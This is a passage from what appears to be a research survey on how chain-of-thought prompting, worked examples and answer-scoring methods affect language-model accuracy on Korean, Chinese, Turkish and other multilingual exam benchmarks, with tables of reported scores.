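| Social science | 59.1 → 52.2 | 58.1 → 47.2 | 51.2 → 33.0 |
| Humanities | 49.3 → 41.4 | 51.5 → 39.7 | 41.2 → 27.2 |
| Other | 50.4 → 45.2 | 49.4 → 40.5 | 46.3 → 29.6 |

Eleven of the 12 scores fell, and each model lost least, or gained slightly, in STEM. Part of this difference between subjects comes from the models' starting scores. A model that falls toward the 25% expected from guessing loses the most points where it started highest. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 70% of its score above guessing in both STEM and social science, so the two subjects hardly differ for that model. By this measure, Gemini Pro and Qwen-14B still lost more in humanities than in STEM.

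With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 15 points lower overall on the Taiwanese exams but 7 points higher on the Turkish ones. A general inability to benefit from reasoning steps outside English can't explain both results. The two studies used different exemplars, questions and methods of extracting answers, and may have used different versions of the model.

### Questions that models had already failed

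One Korean model appears to gain in every subject, but the choice of questions may have caused much of that gain. For *KMMLU*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 35,030 four-option questions in 45 subjects from Korean exams, most of them for professional licenses. Because long replies are expensive, they compared direct answering with CoT only on KMMLU-Hard, a subset of 4,104 questions, using five exemplars in each prompt.

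| Model | STEM | Applied science | Humanities and social science | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | 14.4 → 28.0 | 14.6 → 24.8 | 20.6 → 30.2 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 17.1 → 27.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.6 → 30.9 | 28.3 → 34.8 | 33.4 → 19.7 | 30.6 → 20.1 | 30.5 → 25.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.4 → 23.3 | 21.0 → 23.7 | 19.7 → 15.4 | 21.3 → 20.3 | 21.1 → 20.7 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 24.4 → 19.0 | 24.3 → 18.7 | 18.5 → 16.5 | 23.1 → 18.4 | 22.6 → 18.2 |

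HyperCLOVA X, Naver's model for Korean and English, gained 10 points overall and improved in every group. Son and colleagues take this as a sign that models developed mainly for other languages struggle to write reliable explanations in Korean.

A question qualified for the subset if at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X itself had answered it wrongly. This selection lowers those models' direct scores and can make a new prompt appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose a model that always picks its most probable answer guesses on 100 four-option questions and gets about 25 right. If researchers keep only the 75 it missed and repeat the same prompt, it scores zero. A new prompt leads to new guesses, about a quarter of which are right, so the score rises by about 25 percentage points although the model knows nothing.

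With direct answering, HyperCLOVA X got 53.4% of all KMMLU questions right, but only 17.1% of those in the subset. With CoT, it got 27.1% on the subset, barely above guessing. Part of this gain may be real, but results on these questions alone can't show how much of it is due to the way the questions were selected.

The selection may have been stricter than the paper states. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 42.5% of all KMMLU questions correctly, so the four models can't all have been right on more than 42.5%. Even if they were all right on that many, HyperCLOVA X would have answered about 19% of the remaining questions correctly, which is more than it did on the subset. The calculation is approximate because the subset takes between 23 and 100 questions from each subject.

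Faulty questions add to the problem. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o found errors in 7.7% of KMMLU's test questions. Some gave away the answer, while others were unclear or had no proper answer. Models tend to fail unclear questions, so these are probably more common in a subset of questions chosen because models failed them. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which presents a Chinese test, instead builds its hard subset from eight whole subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry, regardless of which questions models missed.

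Comparing subjects within KMMLU-Hard is somewhat safer, since the questions in every subject were selected the same way. GPT-4 Turbo gained 2.3 points in STEM and 6.6 in applied science but lost 13.7 in humanities and social science. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores moved in the same directions but by less, and HyperCLOVA X gained more in STEM than in humanities and social science. Qwen-72B-Chat, which was not used to select the questions, lost less in humanities and social science than in STEM, but all its scores were below those expected from random guessing.

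### Why scores fall outside mathematics

Researchers have offered several explanations for these losses, which were less common in Sprague and colleagues' English tests.

Son and colleagues point to local knowledge, having found that about a fifth of a sample of KMMLU questions required knowledge of Korean culture, regions or law. A model that lacks such knowledge may make up a fact while writing its steps and then rely on it. Tam and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the Taiwanese exams and traced most errors to incorrect facts about the world, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' results in English.

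Local knowledge can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 lost 4 to 7 points in Gaokao biology, which is much the same everywhere. It also lost about 3 points on SAT English, where the language and culture were American. Qwen-14B, which was trained largely on Chinese and English text, lost about 12 points in the humanities on the Taiwanese exams.

Replies that a program can't read may account for part of the losses. Huang and colleagues reported no zero-shot CoT scores for their Chinese test because they often could not extract the chosen option from the replies. If researchers score such replies as wrong, CoT will appear to hurt accuracy even if the reasoning is sound. This may also help explain why GPT-4 Turbo scored 19.7% in Korean humanities and social science, which is below chance.

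Unreadable replies would by themselves produce a difference between subjects only if models followed the format less well in some subjects than in others. But they could turn a small gain into a loss. If reasoning steps add 10 points in mathematics and 1 in history, and unreadable replies lower both scores by 6 points, the result is a gain of 4 in mathematics and a loss of 5 in history. That resembles GPT-4's results on the Gaokao, although the AGIEval paper does not report how many replies were unreadable.

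The subject groups also contain different subjects in each exam. In the Taiwanese test, six of the seven "humanities" subjects are in law, taxation or finance, including one on preventing money laundering. Korea's "humanities and social science" includes accounting, while the Turkish group has history, geography, philosophy and religion. A law question may require the wording of a rule, and an accounting question may require a calculation. The size of a loss in "humanities" therefore can't be compared across countries, even for the same model.

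### Chinese and Korean exams since 2025

As in mathematics, newer tests often omit direct answering. For example, the model-testing tool EvalScope runs CMMLU, a Chinese test of 11,582 questions, with a Chinese CoT prompt by default.

*Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) tested CoT on questions about Hong Kong and general school subjects. Every model's average score fell with a zero-shot CoT prompt, as in earlier results on CMMLU. But several models improved in STEM, including DeepSeek-V3 and models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families.

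When given a worked example of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GLM-4-9B-Chat gained more than 5 points in STEM and a little in social science, but no model gained in the humanities. This is the clearest repetition of the older pattern. Because the models include a strong one from a Chinese developer, a lack of Chinese training text is unlikely to explain why there was no gain in the humanities.

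Hong and colleagues took a different approach. They built two cleaner Korean tests, one from technical qualification exams and one from licensing exams for 14 professions such as lawyer, accountant and pharmacist. For several models, they compared results with the built-in reasoning mode off and on:

| Model | Technical exams, off → on | Professional exams, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57.3 → 65.7 | 53.0 → 60.2 |
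| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 → 68.8 | 58.9 → 61.1 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 64.8 → 72.7 | 60.0 → 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.5 → 74.5 | 62.1 → 68.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.9 → 79.4 | 74.5 → 77.7 |

Every model improved on both tests. The prompt asked for steps in both conditions, so the table shows what the reasoning mode adds to ordinary CoT, not what steps add to a direct answer. The language of the instructions also changed for some models, because the researchers gave ordinary models Korean instructions but reported each reasoning model's better result from Korean or English instructions. For Qwen3-32B, the choice of language changed the score by less than half a point on each test.

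The gains from the reasoning mode varied by profession. Many models improved on the exam for public accountants, which involves a lot of calculation, but most models showed no significant gain on the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents.

Hong and colleagues also let Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason for longer. Overall scores on the professional exams rose with the amount of reasoning, but both models improved very little on the exams for judicial scriveners and herbal pharmacists. The result for judicial scriveners suggests that longer reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge of Korean law, but that exam had only 198 questions, so the study could have missed a gain of a few points.

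## How do worked examples change the effect?

Worked examples made a large difference to the models of 2022, especially on questions in languages other than English. For most recent models, adding them to a request for step-by-step reasoning does little to improve accuracy on English mathematics problems. There is much less evidence on recent models in other languages.

A worked example can show a model several things at once. The German solution to the problem about Roger's tennis balls ends "5 + 6 = 11. Die Antwort ist 11." It shows that the working comes first, that it should be in German, and how to state the final answer so that a program can find it. It also shows a method, which is to work out how many balls the cans hold and then add the ones Roger already had. For a model that follows instructions well, a sentence or two of instruction can be enough to set the format and language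 and get it to write out its steps, and the model may already be able to use the method.

### Exemplars in the direct prompt

In a few-shot comparison, the direct prompt usually contains exemplars too, but they show only questions and answers. These exemplars can raise accuracy without any reasoning steps. Yüksel and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on the Turkish exam with direct answering, once with no exemplars and once with five. Eleven models improved with exemplars, by 0.8 to 20.5 points. The gains can't come from fewer unreadable replies, because the researchers took the most probable option as each model's answer. The exemplars probably made it clearer that the next token should be a letter.

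Few-shot CoT adds both exemplars and reasoning steps, so comparing it with zero-shot direct answering can't separate their effects. Gemma 7B scored 23.1% with zero-shot direct answering and 34.0% with few-shot CoT, an apparent gain of 10.9 points from the steps. But it scored 43.6% with five answer-only exemplars, so the steps lowered its accuracy by 9.6 points.

Sprague and colleagues added exemplars to both prompts on 12 of their 20 datasets, from one on MuSR to eight on GSM8K. With one exception, the same datasets gained from CoT as in the zero-shot tests, although the size of the gain changed on some symbolic ones. The exception was the part of MuSR about assigning people to tasks, where CoT helped only when exemplars were added. The researchers suggest that the last step towards the answer in this task is hard to describe in an instruction but clear in an example, so the exemplar may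 have supplied a method.

The other eight datasets, which include three of the five commonsense tests and both parts of ARC, had no few-shot prompts. On the datasets that did, the difference between subjects doesn't depend on whether the prompt includes examples. Examples can still change the size of a gain. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, they cut GPT-4's gain on SAT mathematics from 30 points to 18.

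### The language of the exemplars

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* provides the clearest evidence that exemplars matter outside English. The researchers gave PaLM six exemplars whose solutions were always in English. The exemplar questions were all in the language of the test problem, all in English, or one each in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

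| Language of the test problem | Exemplars in the same language | Mixed exemplars | English exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.4% | 57.6% | 62.4% |
| German | 53.6% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Spanish | 58.0% | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| French | 51.2% | 43.2% | 37.2% |
| Russian | 55.6% | 48.0% | 23.6% |
| Chinese | 46.0% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Japanese | 49.6% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Thai | 49.6% | 46.8% | 17.2% |
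| Telugu | 46.8% | 46.4% | 30.0% |
| Bengali | 46.4% | 48.4% | 34.4% |
| Swahili | 44.4% | 43.6% | 24.8% |
| Average of four low-resource languages | 46.8% | 46.3% | 26.6% |
| Average of all eleven | 51.3% | 48.7% | 34.7% |

English exemplars lowered accuracy in every other language, and in Thai and Russian they removed almost all of the gain from CoT. With English exemplars, PaLM scored 17.2% in Thai and 23.6% in Russian, compared with 16.8% and 22.0% for direct answering with exemplars in those languages. A test that used only English exemplars could have suggested that CoT doesn't help in Thai.

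The mixed exemplars did almost as well as those in the language of the problem, even in the four low-resource languages, none of which appeared in the mixed prompt. PaLM could evidently solve a Swahili problem without a Swahili exemplar. The English exemplars had the same answer format, also included written steps and used similar methods. But none paired a question in another language with a solution in English, and that pairing is probably what PaLM needed. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report what PaLM wrote after English exemplars.

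The amount of training text in a language does not explain the losses well. Russian lost 32 points, as many as Thai, while Bengali lost 12, slightly fewer than French.

### The number of exemplars

The researchers also varied the number of exemplars for PaLM, this time with both questions and steps in the language of the problem.

| Exemplars | English | Average of six high-resource languages | Average of four low-resource languages | Average of all eleven |
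|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 39.7% | 34.8% | 38.9% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 44.0% | 39.8% | 43.7% |
| 4 | 58.8% | 45.5% | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 47.9% | 44.9% | 48.1% |

With one exemplar that showed steps, PaLM averaged 38.9%, about twice the 18.6% it scored with six exemplars that showed only answers. Going from one to six exemplars with steps added 9 points, about half of them from the second exemplar. This suggests that the exemplars helped mainly by prompting PaLM to write steps, and less by showing a range of methods. The study had no zero-shot condition, so it can't show how much of the effect an instruction alone would have produced.

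Using more exemplars raised scores by similar amounts in English (11.6 points), the high-resource languages (8.2) and the low-resource ones (10.1). Exemplars took more tokens in some languages, averaging 95 in English but 193 in Thai and 199 in Telugu.

Exemplars can also contain mistakes. On XL-WiC, the word-meaning test on which CoT lowered PaLM's accuracy, two of the four exemplars ask about the wrong word. In one, the marked word is the German "Hausmeister" but the question is about the French "éclater". These mistakes make the test a poor guide to what good exemplars would do, though they can't fully explain the loss if the direct prompt contained them too.

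### Recent models on English mathematics

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether exemplars still help newer models. They tested open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, on the full GSM8K test set and 5,000 MATH problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and format its final answer in a box. The study therefore measures what exemplars add to zero-shot CoT, not the gain from CoT itself.

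On GSM8K, zero-shot prompts did better than few-shot ones when the scoring program read the number in the box as the answer. Exemplars had seemed to help because widely used scoring programs take the last number in a reply instead. If a reply puts 18 in the box and then mentions "7 days", such a program reads the answer as 7. Models that had seen exemplars tended to copy their ending, "So the answer is", which the program could read. The first comparison to use the boxed number corrected only the zero-shot scores, but later ones corrected the scores for every prompt.

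Using the old scoring, the researchers also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx". Accuracy fell when they masked the questions, and fell further when they masked the working as well. The phrase "So the answer is" still helped when it was almost all that remained, but the benefit disappeared once they masked that too. Much of the exemplars' benefit evidently came from showing the format.

Using corrected scoring, the researchers compared seven ways of choosing eight exemplars from the training problems, including random choice and choosing problems with complex solutions. Most gave no higher accuracy than a zero-shot prompt. They then varied the number of exemplars for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. Accuracy on GSM8K improved by only about 0.2 points, and on MATH nearly every few-shot prompt did worse than the zero-shot one.

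These results don't rule out a small benefit from worked examples. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B failed 91 problems with both prompts, another 92 with only the zero-shot prompt, and another 91 with only the eight-exemplar prompt. The two accuracies differ by one problem out of 1,319, but the 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, is about ±2 percentage points.

The exemplars might have been too easy for such models, so the researchers gave Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1. The models usually did better with these new exemplars than with the traditional ones, and sometimes better than with none. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, did better on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with a zero-shot prompt, but there was no consistent improvement across the tests.

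In a final test, Cheng and colleagues masked half the tokens in the exemplars, masked every word, or shuffled the words. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, and Qwen2.5 72B sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens masked. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. They also found low attention weights on the exemplars in Qwen2.5 7B. These weights determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token.

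Adding exemplars changed whether Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on 183 problems, or 14% of the test, so it is probably too strong to say that the model ignores them. The numbers of answers that became right and became wrong were almost equal, so overall accuracy barely changed. Unrelated text of the same length might have had the same effect.

### Steps in words or in code

Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025), in *When natural language is not enough*, compared two kinds of worked example on MGSM's ten non-English languages. One gave the solution in ordinary sentences, and the other in Python code with comments in the language of the problem. Both did better than direct answering for the GPT and Llama 2 models, but not for Mistral 7B. They conclude that code works better than sentences, particularly in low-resource languages.

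One language accounts for much of the difference. The averages below come from the scores for individual languages. The code results in the Llama row are from Code Llama 70B, a version trained for programming.

| Model | Telugu: direct | Telugu: sentences | Telugu: code | Other nine: direct | Other nine: sentences | Other nine: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.4% | 25.4% | 41.2% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
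| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 39.2% | 41.0% | 53.1% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.2% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.0% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 53.8% | 52.4% | 52.0% |

In Telugu, GPT-4 scored 15.8 points higher with code than with sentences, but the average gain in the other nine languages was only 0.3 points. The GPT-4 results cover only the first 100 problems in each language.

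The code may have helped less than it could have, because the models apparently had to state the result themselves. In one published reply, GPT-4 writes a function that would return 50 but then answers 16. Sprague and colleagues instead used an external solver to run the model's program.

The sizes of the gains in this study are also uncertain because some of the direct-answering scores look too high. GPT-4 scored 94.6% on the English problems with direct answering. Its prompt asked for a particular answer format but didn't forbid steps, so the model may well have written them. Unrequested steps can't easily explain Llama 2 7B's direct score of 64.6%, though. Sprague and colleagues found that the chat version of that model averaged only 17.2% across four mathematics tests, even with CoT.

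In the study, exemplars only partly controlled the language of the steps. When the exemplar solutions were in the language of the problem, GPT-4 replied in that language 83% of the time for the six high-resource languages but 53% of the time for the four low-resource ones. When the exemplar solutions were in English, it still used the language of the problem in 40% of replies for the high-resource languages and 27% for the low-resource ones. A score for "native-language steps" may therefore include many solutions written in English, especially for problems in languages such as Bengali and Swahili.

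The GPT models did about as well with four worked examples as with six. Smaller models improved with more examples, while Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral's developer, got worse.

### Steps without a request

Newer models often write explanations even when the exemplars contain only answers, so a few-shot comparison can't rely on answer-only exemplars to produce bare answers. On the Turkish exam, six of the seven commercial models in Yüksel and colleagues' main direct-answering test did so after five such exemplars. The six were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three Claude 3 models.

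The measured gain therefore understates how much reasoning steps help these models. GPT-4o still gained 25 points in mathematics, so the steps it wrote unasked were probably shorter or less frequent than those it wrote on request. By contrast, answer-only examples stopped nearly all of the long direct replies on GSM8K in the models that Ariel and colleagues tested.

Meincke and colleagues found the same habit without exemplars. They gave models PhD-level science questions with an instruction to answer directly, an instruction to think step by step, or no instruction about how to answer. Many models wrote out steps even with no instruction. Telling a model to answer directly may therefore lower its accuracy by stopping it from writing the steps it normally would, and the CoT gain partly measures that loss.

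Among the models that were not reasoning-trained, GPT-4o mini had the smallest average gain from step-by-step prompts, 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. These prompts also often made answers less consistent. The researchers counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts, and by this measure Sonnet 3.5 improved by 10.1%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%. This measure magnifies small lapses, because a model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly each time has only a 60% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row.

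Asking for steps changed the average scores of the reasoning-trained models only slightly, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less consistent. The number of questions that model got right on every attempt fell by 13.1%. Replies took 20–80% longer with the reasoning-trained models and 35–600% longer with the others.

### Which models and languages still need exemplars

Exemplars still help some weak models to reason. With corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues found clear improvements in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, which a more readable format can't explain. Model size isn't the only factor in whether exemplars help, because Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them despite being much smaller than the two 7B models. The researchers suggest that newer models learned from so many step-by-step solutions in training that a few more in the prompt teach them nothing.

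Stronger models may still benefit from worked examples when a task has an unusual final step, as in MuSR's team assignments, or when a program can read only one answer format. Whether they need worked examples in other languages is less certain. A worked example helped some strong models in STEM on the Hong Kong exams, but it may have helped as much by showing the answer format as by showing the reasoning.

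The experiment with PaLM is still the strongest evidence for low-resource languages. Its practical lesson is that exemplars with reasoning steps in English should not all have English questions, and that questions in a few other languages may be enough. A current model might need only an instruction to reason in English. To test this, researchers would have to give the model the same problems in Thai or Swahili with zero-shot and few-shot prompts, check which language it reasoned in, and also collect direct answers short enough to contain no steps.

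## How much of the difference between languages comes from how answers are scored?

Scoring can account for a large part of the measured difference between languages, and for most of an apparent loss from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Giving GPT-4o room for longer replies halved the gap between its Uzbek and Ukrainian scores. On a set of local exams in 44 languages, Llama 3.1 70B scored 10 points lower with CoT, but only 2.7 points lower among replies in which a program could find an answer. Scoring doesn't explain everything, though, because Qwen2.5 14B scored more than 9 points lower with CoT on the same exams even among such replies.

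### Local exams in 44 languages

These results come from *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), which gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries. The sources are school and university exams, professional exams in fields such as medicine and law, and tests for driving and marine licenses. About 60% of the questions were new, and the rest came from existing tests, including TurkishMMLU. Native speakers compared the new questions with the original documents and removed those that depended on an image or table.

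Running every question is expensive, so the researchers built an evaluation set of 22,635 questions with four options each. They compared 5-shot prompts, whose examples showed only answers, with zero-shot prompts that ended in a translation of "let's think step by step". The table shows results for three models, since replaced by newer ones, with instructions in the language of the question. "Humanities" includes social science and general knowledge, and "STEM" includes applied subjects such as agriculture.

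| Subject group | Questions | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 13,294 | 79.0 → 79.9 | 71.2 → 61.9 | 61.4 → 48.6 |
| STEM | 2,478 | 74.2 → 78.6 | 69.9 → 57.5 | 60.9 → 44.4 |
| Business and health | 1,964 | 76.8 → 80.4 | 74.2 → 63.5 | 66.0 → 51.6 |
| Professional exams | 3,165 | 70.1 → 73.8 | 64.4 → 56.7 | 57.1 → 41.6 |
| Licenses | 1,736 | 82.1 → 81.1 | 73.7 → 58.4 | 65.1 → 46.9 |
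| All | 22,635 | 77.3 → 79.0 | 70.6 → 60.6 | 61.4 → 47.3 |

GPT-4o improved most in STEM and professional exams, much as in English. Romanou and colleagues write that the other two models lost most in subjects that need more mathematical reasoning. Both did lose more in STEM than in the humanities, but their largest losses were on license exams, where a typical question is about a traffic rule, so poor mathematical reasoning can't be the main reason for the losses.

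The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning steps, because the CoT prompt also omits the exemplars used in the 5-shot prompt and was run with a limit of 1,024 output tokens instead of 512. If the exemplars raised accuracy by 5 points and the steps raised it by 3, CoT would appear to lower accuracy by 2 points.

### Replies without a readable answer

Romanou and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if their program could not find one of the four options in it. They also calculated accuracy on the readable replies alone. The last two columns below show how much each measure changed from 5-shot to CoT, in percentage points.

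| Model | Language of instructions | Unreadable, 5-shot → CoT | Change, all replies | Change, readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Question's language | 2.5% → 0.2% | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| | English | 2.2% → 0.2% | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Question's language | 0.0% → 10.9% | −10.0 | −2.7 |
| | English | 0.0% → 17.0% | −14.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Question's language | 1.5% → 10.9% | −14.1 | −9.3 |
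| | English | 0.0% → 1.9% | −10.7 | −9.7 |

When only readable replies are counted, most of GPT-4o's gain with instructions in the question's language disappears, as does most of Llama's loss. But Qwen still did about 10 points worse with CoT when English instructions made nearly all of its replies readable. The lack of exemplars may have lowered its accuracy, or the written steps may have led to wrong answers.

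Accuracy on readable replies can also mislead, because the unreadable ones may come from harder questions or from languages the model handles badly. Calculating the best and worst cases is safer. If every unreadable CoT reply from Llama had contained the right answer, its score would have been 71.5% instead of 60.6%, so its true change with instructions in the question's language lies between −10.0 and +0.9 points. The same method puts GPT-4o's change between −0.8 and +1.9 points, so it may not have gained at all. Qwen's change lies between −15.6 and −3.2 points, so it lost accuracy however its unreadable replies are scored.

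The 5-shot score for a fourth model, Aya Expanse 32B, conflicts with the paper's other figures. The paper gives 52.4% with instructions in the question's language, but it also reports that 16.9% of those replies were unreadable and that 56.2% of the rest were right, which implies an overall score of 46.7%. Averaging the model's scores by subject also gives 46.7%. With this figure, Aya gains 4.7 points from CoT instead of losing the reported 1 point, mostly because fewer of its replies are unreadable.

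*P-MMEval* (2024), a set of multilingual tests, also reports that in models under 7 billion parameters, answer extraction failed much more often with CoT than with direct answering. It therefore used direct answering for those models.

### How unreadable answers create a loss

A simple calculation shows how unreadable replies can produce a negative CoT gain, and a difference between languages, without any change in what the model can solve. If these replies are spread evenly over the questions, the score is:

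score = accuracy × (1 − share of unreadable replies)

Suppose a model picks the right answer to 70% of the questions in both English and Uzbek, and all its direct answers are readable. With CoT, 2% of its replies in English and 16% in Uzbek are unreadable. The table shows the model's scores if CoT doesn't change how often it picks the right answer, and if CoT raises that rate to 75% in both languages.

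| Invented example | Direct answering | CoT, steps have no effect | CoT, steps add 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.0% | 68.6% (−1.4) | 73.5% (+3.5) |
| Uzbek | 70.0% | 58.8% (−11.2) | 63.0% (−7.0) |

In the last column, the reasoning steps help equally in both languages, but a researcher would conclude that chain-of-thought prompting helps in English and hurts in Uzbek.

Dropping the unreadable replies corrects the score in this example because they are spread evenly across right and wrong answers. It would not work if the model ran out of room mainly on questions it was going to get wrong. Out of 100 Uzbek questions, the model would then have 70 right answers among 84 readable replies, or 83%. The reasoning steps would appear to add 13 points even though they had no effect.

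### Output limits and tokens

Output limits make some replies unreadable by stopping the model before it reaches its answer. Romanou and colleagues tested this by scoring GPT-4o's 5-shot replies at four limits between 50 and 512 tokens. Going from the lowest to the highest raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, but the effect varied widely between languages:

| Language | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 512 tokens | Total gain |
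|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbek | 51.4% | 66.6% | 68.6% | +17.2 |
| Armenian | 28.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% | +13.1 |
| Malayalam | 57.0% | 61.0% | 69.9% | +12.9 |
| Korean | 60.4% | 62.4% | 68.8% | +8.4 |
| Japanese | 78.6% | 79.4% | 80.0% | +1.4 |
| Ukrainian | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0.0 |

GPT-4o scored 34 points lower in Uzbek than in Ukrainian with a 50-token limit, but the gap fell to 17 points with a 512-token limit. The longer limit added a point or less in 16 of the 44 languages. The Malayalam score rose by almost 9 points between 200 and 512 tokens, so even 512 may have been too few in some languages.

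In the languages that gained most from CoT, GPT-4o often explained the context before answering under the 5-shot prompt, although the exemplars showed only answers. If the output limit is short, the scoring program misses many of these answers in Uzbek, which makes the measured CoT gain too large. If the limit is long, the 5-shot answers already include some reasoning, which makes the measured gain too small. Neither problem arises in Ukrainian if the model gives only a letter there.

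Most of the smaller models were limited to 40 tokens per reply. Aya Expanse 8B scored 37.2%, and 18% of its replies were unreadable. It scored 47.2% with lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing program that normally compares the probabilities of the options instead of reading a reply. The scoring method therefore changed the model's score by 10 points on the same questions.

A fixed token limit also allows less text in some languages than in others. The MGSM exemplars took about twice as many tokens in Telugu as in English, and at that rate a limit of 1,024 tokens allows only about half as much reasoning in Telugu. Newer models may split Telugu more efficiently, but the limit can still matter. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the reasoning model s1-32B wrote an average of 3,821 tokens in the Telugu condition and 1,833 in the English one. Almost all replies in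 the Telugu condition were in English, so longer reasoning, not just the script, must have contributed to the difference.

Token counts also affect the prompt. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using three exemplars instead of the usual five for GPT-4's original multilingual results, because text in some languages takes many more tokens.

### Different subjects in each language

The questions in *INCLUDE* come from local exams, which avoids translation errors but makes the languages hard to compare. The Hebrew set has 500 questions from driving tests and 50 on logic. All 500 Kazakh questions are about history and literature, and all 500 Basque ones come from professional exams. GPT-4o's 5-shot scores were 86% in Hebrew, 80% in Kazakh and 65% in Basque. Because the exams are so different, these scores are a poor measure of how well the model handles each language.

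The mix of subjects also limits how much CoT can help. Romanou and colleagues chose up to 500 questions per language from subjects with regional content and at most 50 from STEM, so STEM makes up only 11% of the set. A single language's STEM score would have a margin of error of about 12 points, too wide to reveal most differences in the CoT gain between languages. The researchers also examined 150 of GPT-4o's errors in six languages and attributed 2.7% to faulty calculation and 38.6% to missing regional knowledge. They had picked subjects in which the model did unusually badly, so the shares may differ in other subjects.

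*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a newer model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The researchers sorted the model's errors in 11 languages by hand. They attributed most errors on *INCLUDE* to gaps in knowledge, most errors on translated competition mathematics to faulty reasoning, and few errors to misunderstanding the question.

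### Separating language from regional knowledge

*INCLUDE-2.0*, a newer version of the test, is designed to separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of a place. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 questions for it, in 91 languages from 86 countries. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into four kinds and translated each question into English. The table gives examples of each kind and two models' accuracy on the originals and translations, averaged over languages.

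| Kind of question | Examples | Gemini 3.5 Flash, original / English | Llama 3.1 8B, original / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Mathematics, physical laws | 81.1 / 75.5 | 37.5 / 53.8 |
| Region-conditional | Speed limits, voting ages | 77.7 / 69.7 | 36.9 / 43.6 |
| Region-anchored | Major events in a country's history | 86.4 / 81.7 | 38.4 / 57.6 |
| Region-embedded | Local cuisine, traditional instruments | 75.2 / 63.3 | 29.5 / 35.4 |

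Llama 3.1 8B scored 16 points higher in English on region-agnostic questions. These need no local knowledge, so its difficulty, like that of most of the open-weight models, probably lies with the languages themselves. Romanou and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and calculated the share it got wrong in the original language. This share was at most 5.8 points higher for questions with regional content than for region-agnostic ones. General difficulty with the language therefore explains much of the drop, and regional knowledge that the model can use only in English explains a smaller part.

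Gemini 3.5 Flash shows the opposite pattern, scoring higher in the original languages for all four kinds. An advantage on local cuisine is plausible, because the model may have learned the facts in the local language. Its 5.6-point lower score in English on mathematics and physical laws is harder to explain. Faulty translations are one possible reason, since people did not check all of them. The largest subject in the test is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about spelling or grammar may make no sense once translated into English.

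Some of the original questions may be faulty too. Taken together, 23 models did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of the questions about regional facts. The share was 34% for questions from Ghana and 30% for those from Nigeria. The researchers interpret this as missing knowledge, but the models did significantly worse than chance on about half of the Ghanaian questions in this group. Missing knowledge alone would leave scores at chance, so an incorrect answer key or a tempting wrong option may be involved.

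*INCLUDE-2.0* handles answer formats more carefully than the first version. The researchers told the models to put the letter of their answer between two tags. If the tags were missing, a program looked for several other patterns, such as a letter on its own or "the answer is B". The researchers calculated scores with and without these other patterns. Every prompt allowed the models to reason before answering, so the results can't show how reasoning affected scores. The researchers also warn against comparing languages or countries, because each has different exams.

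### The same questions in 29 languages

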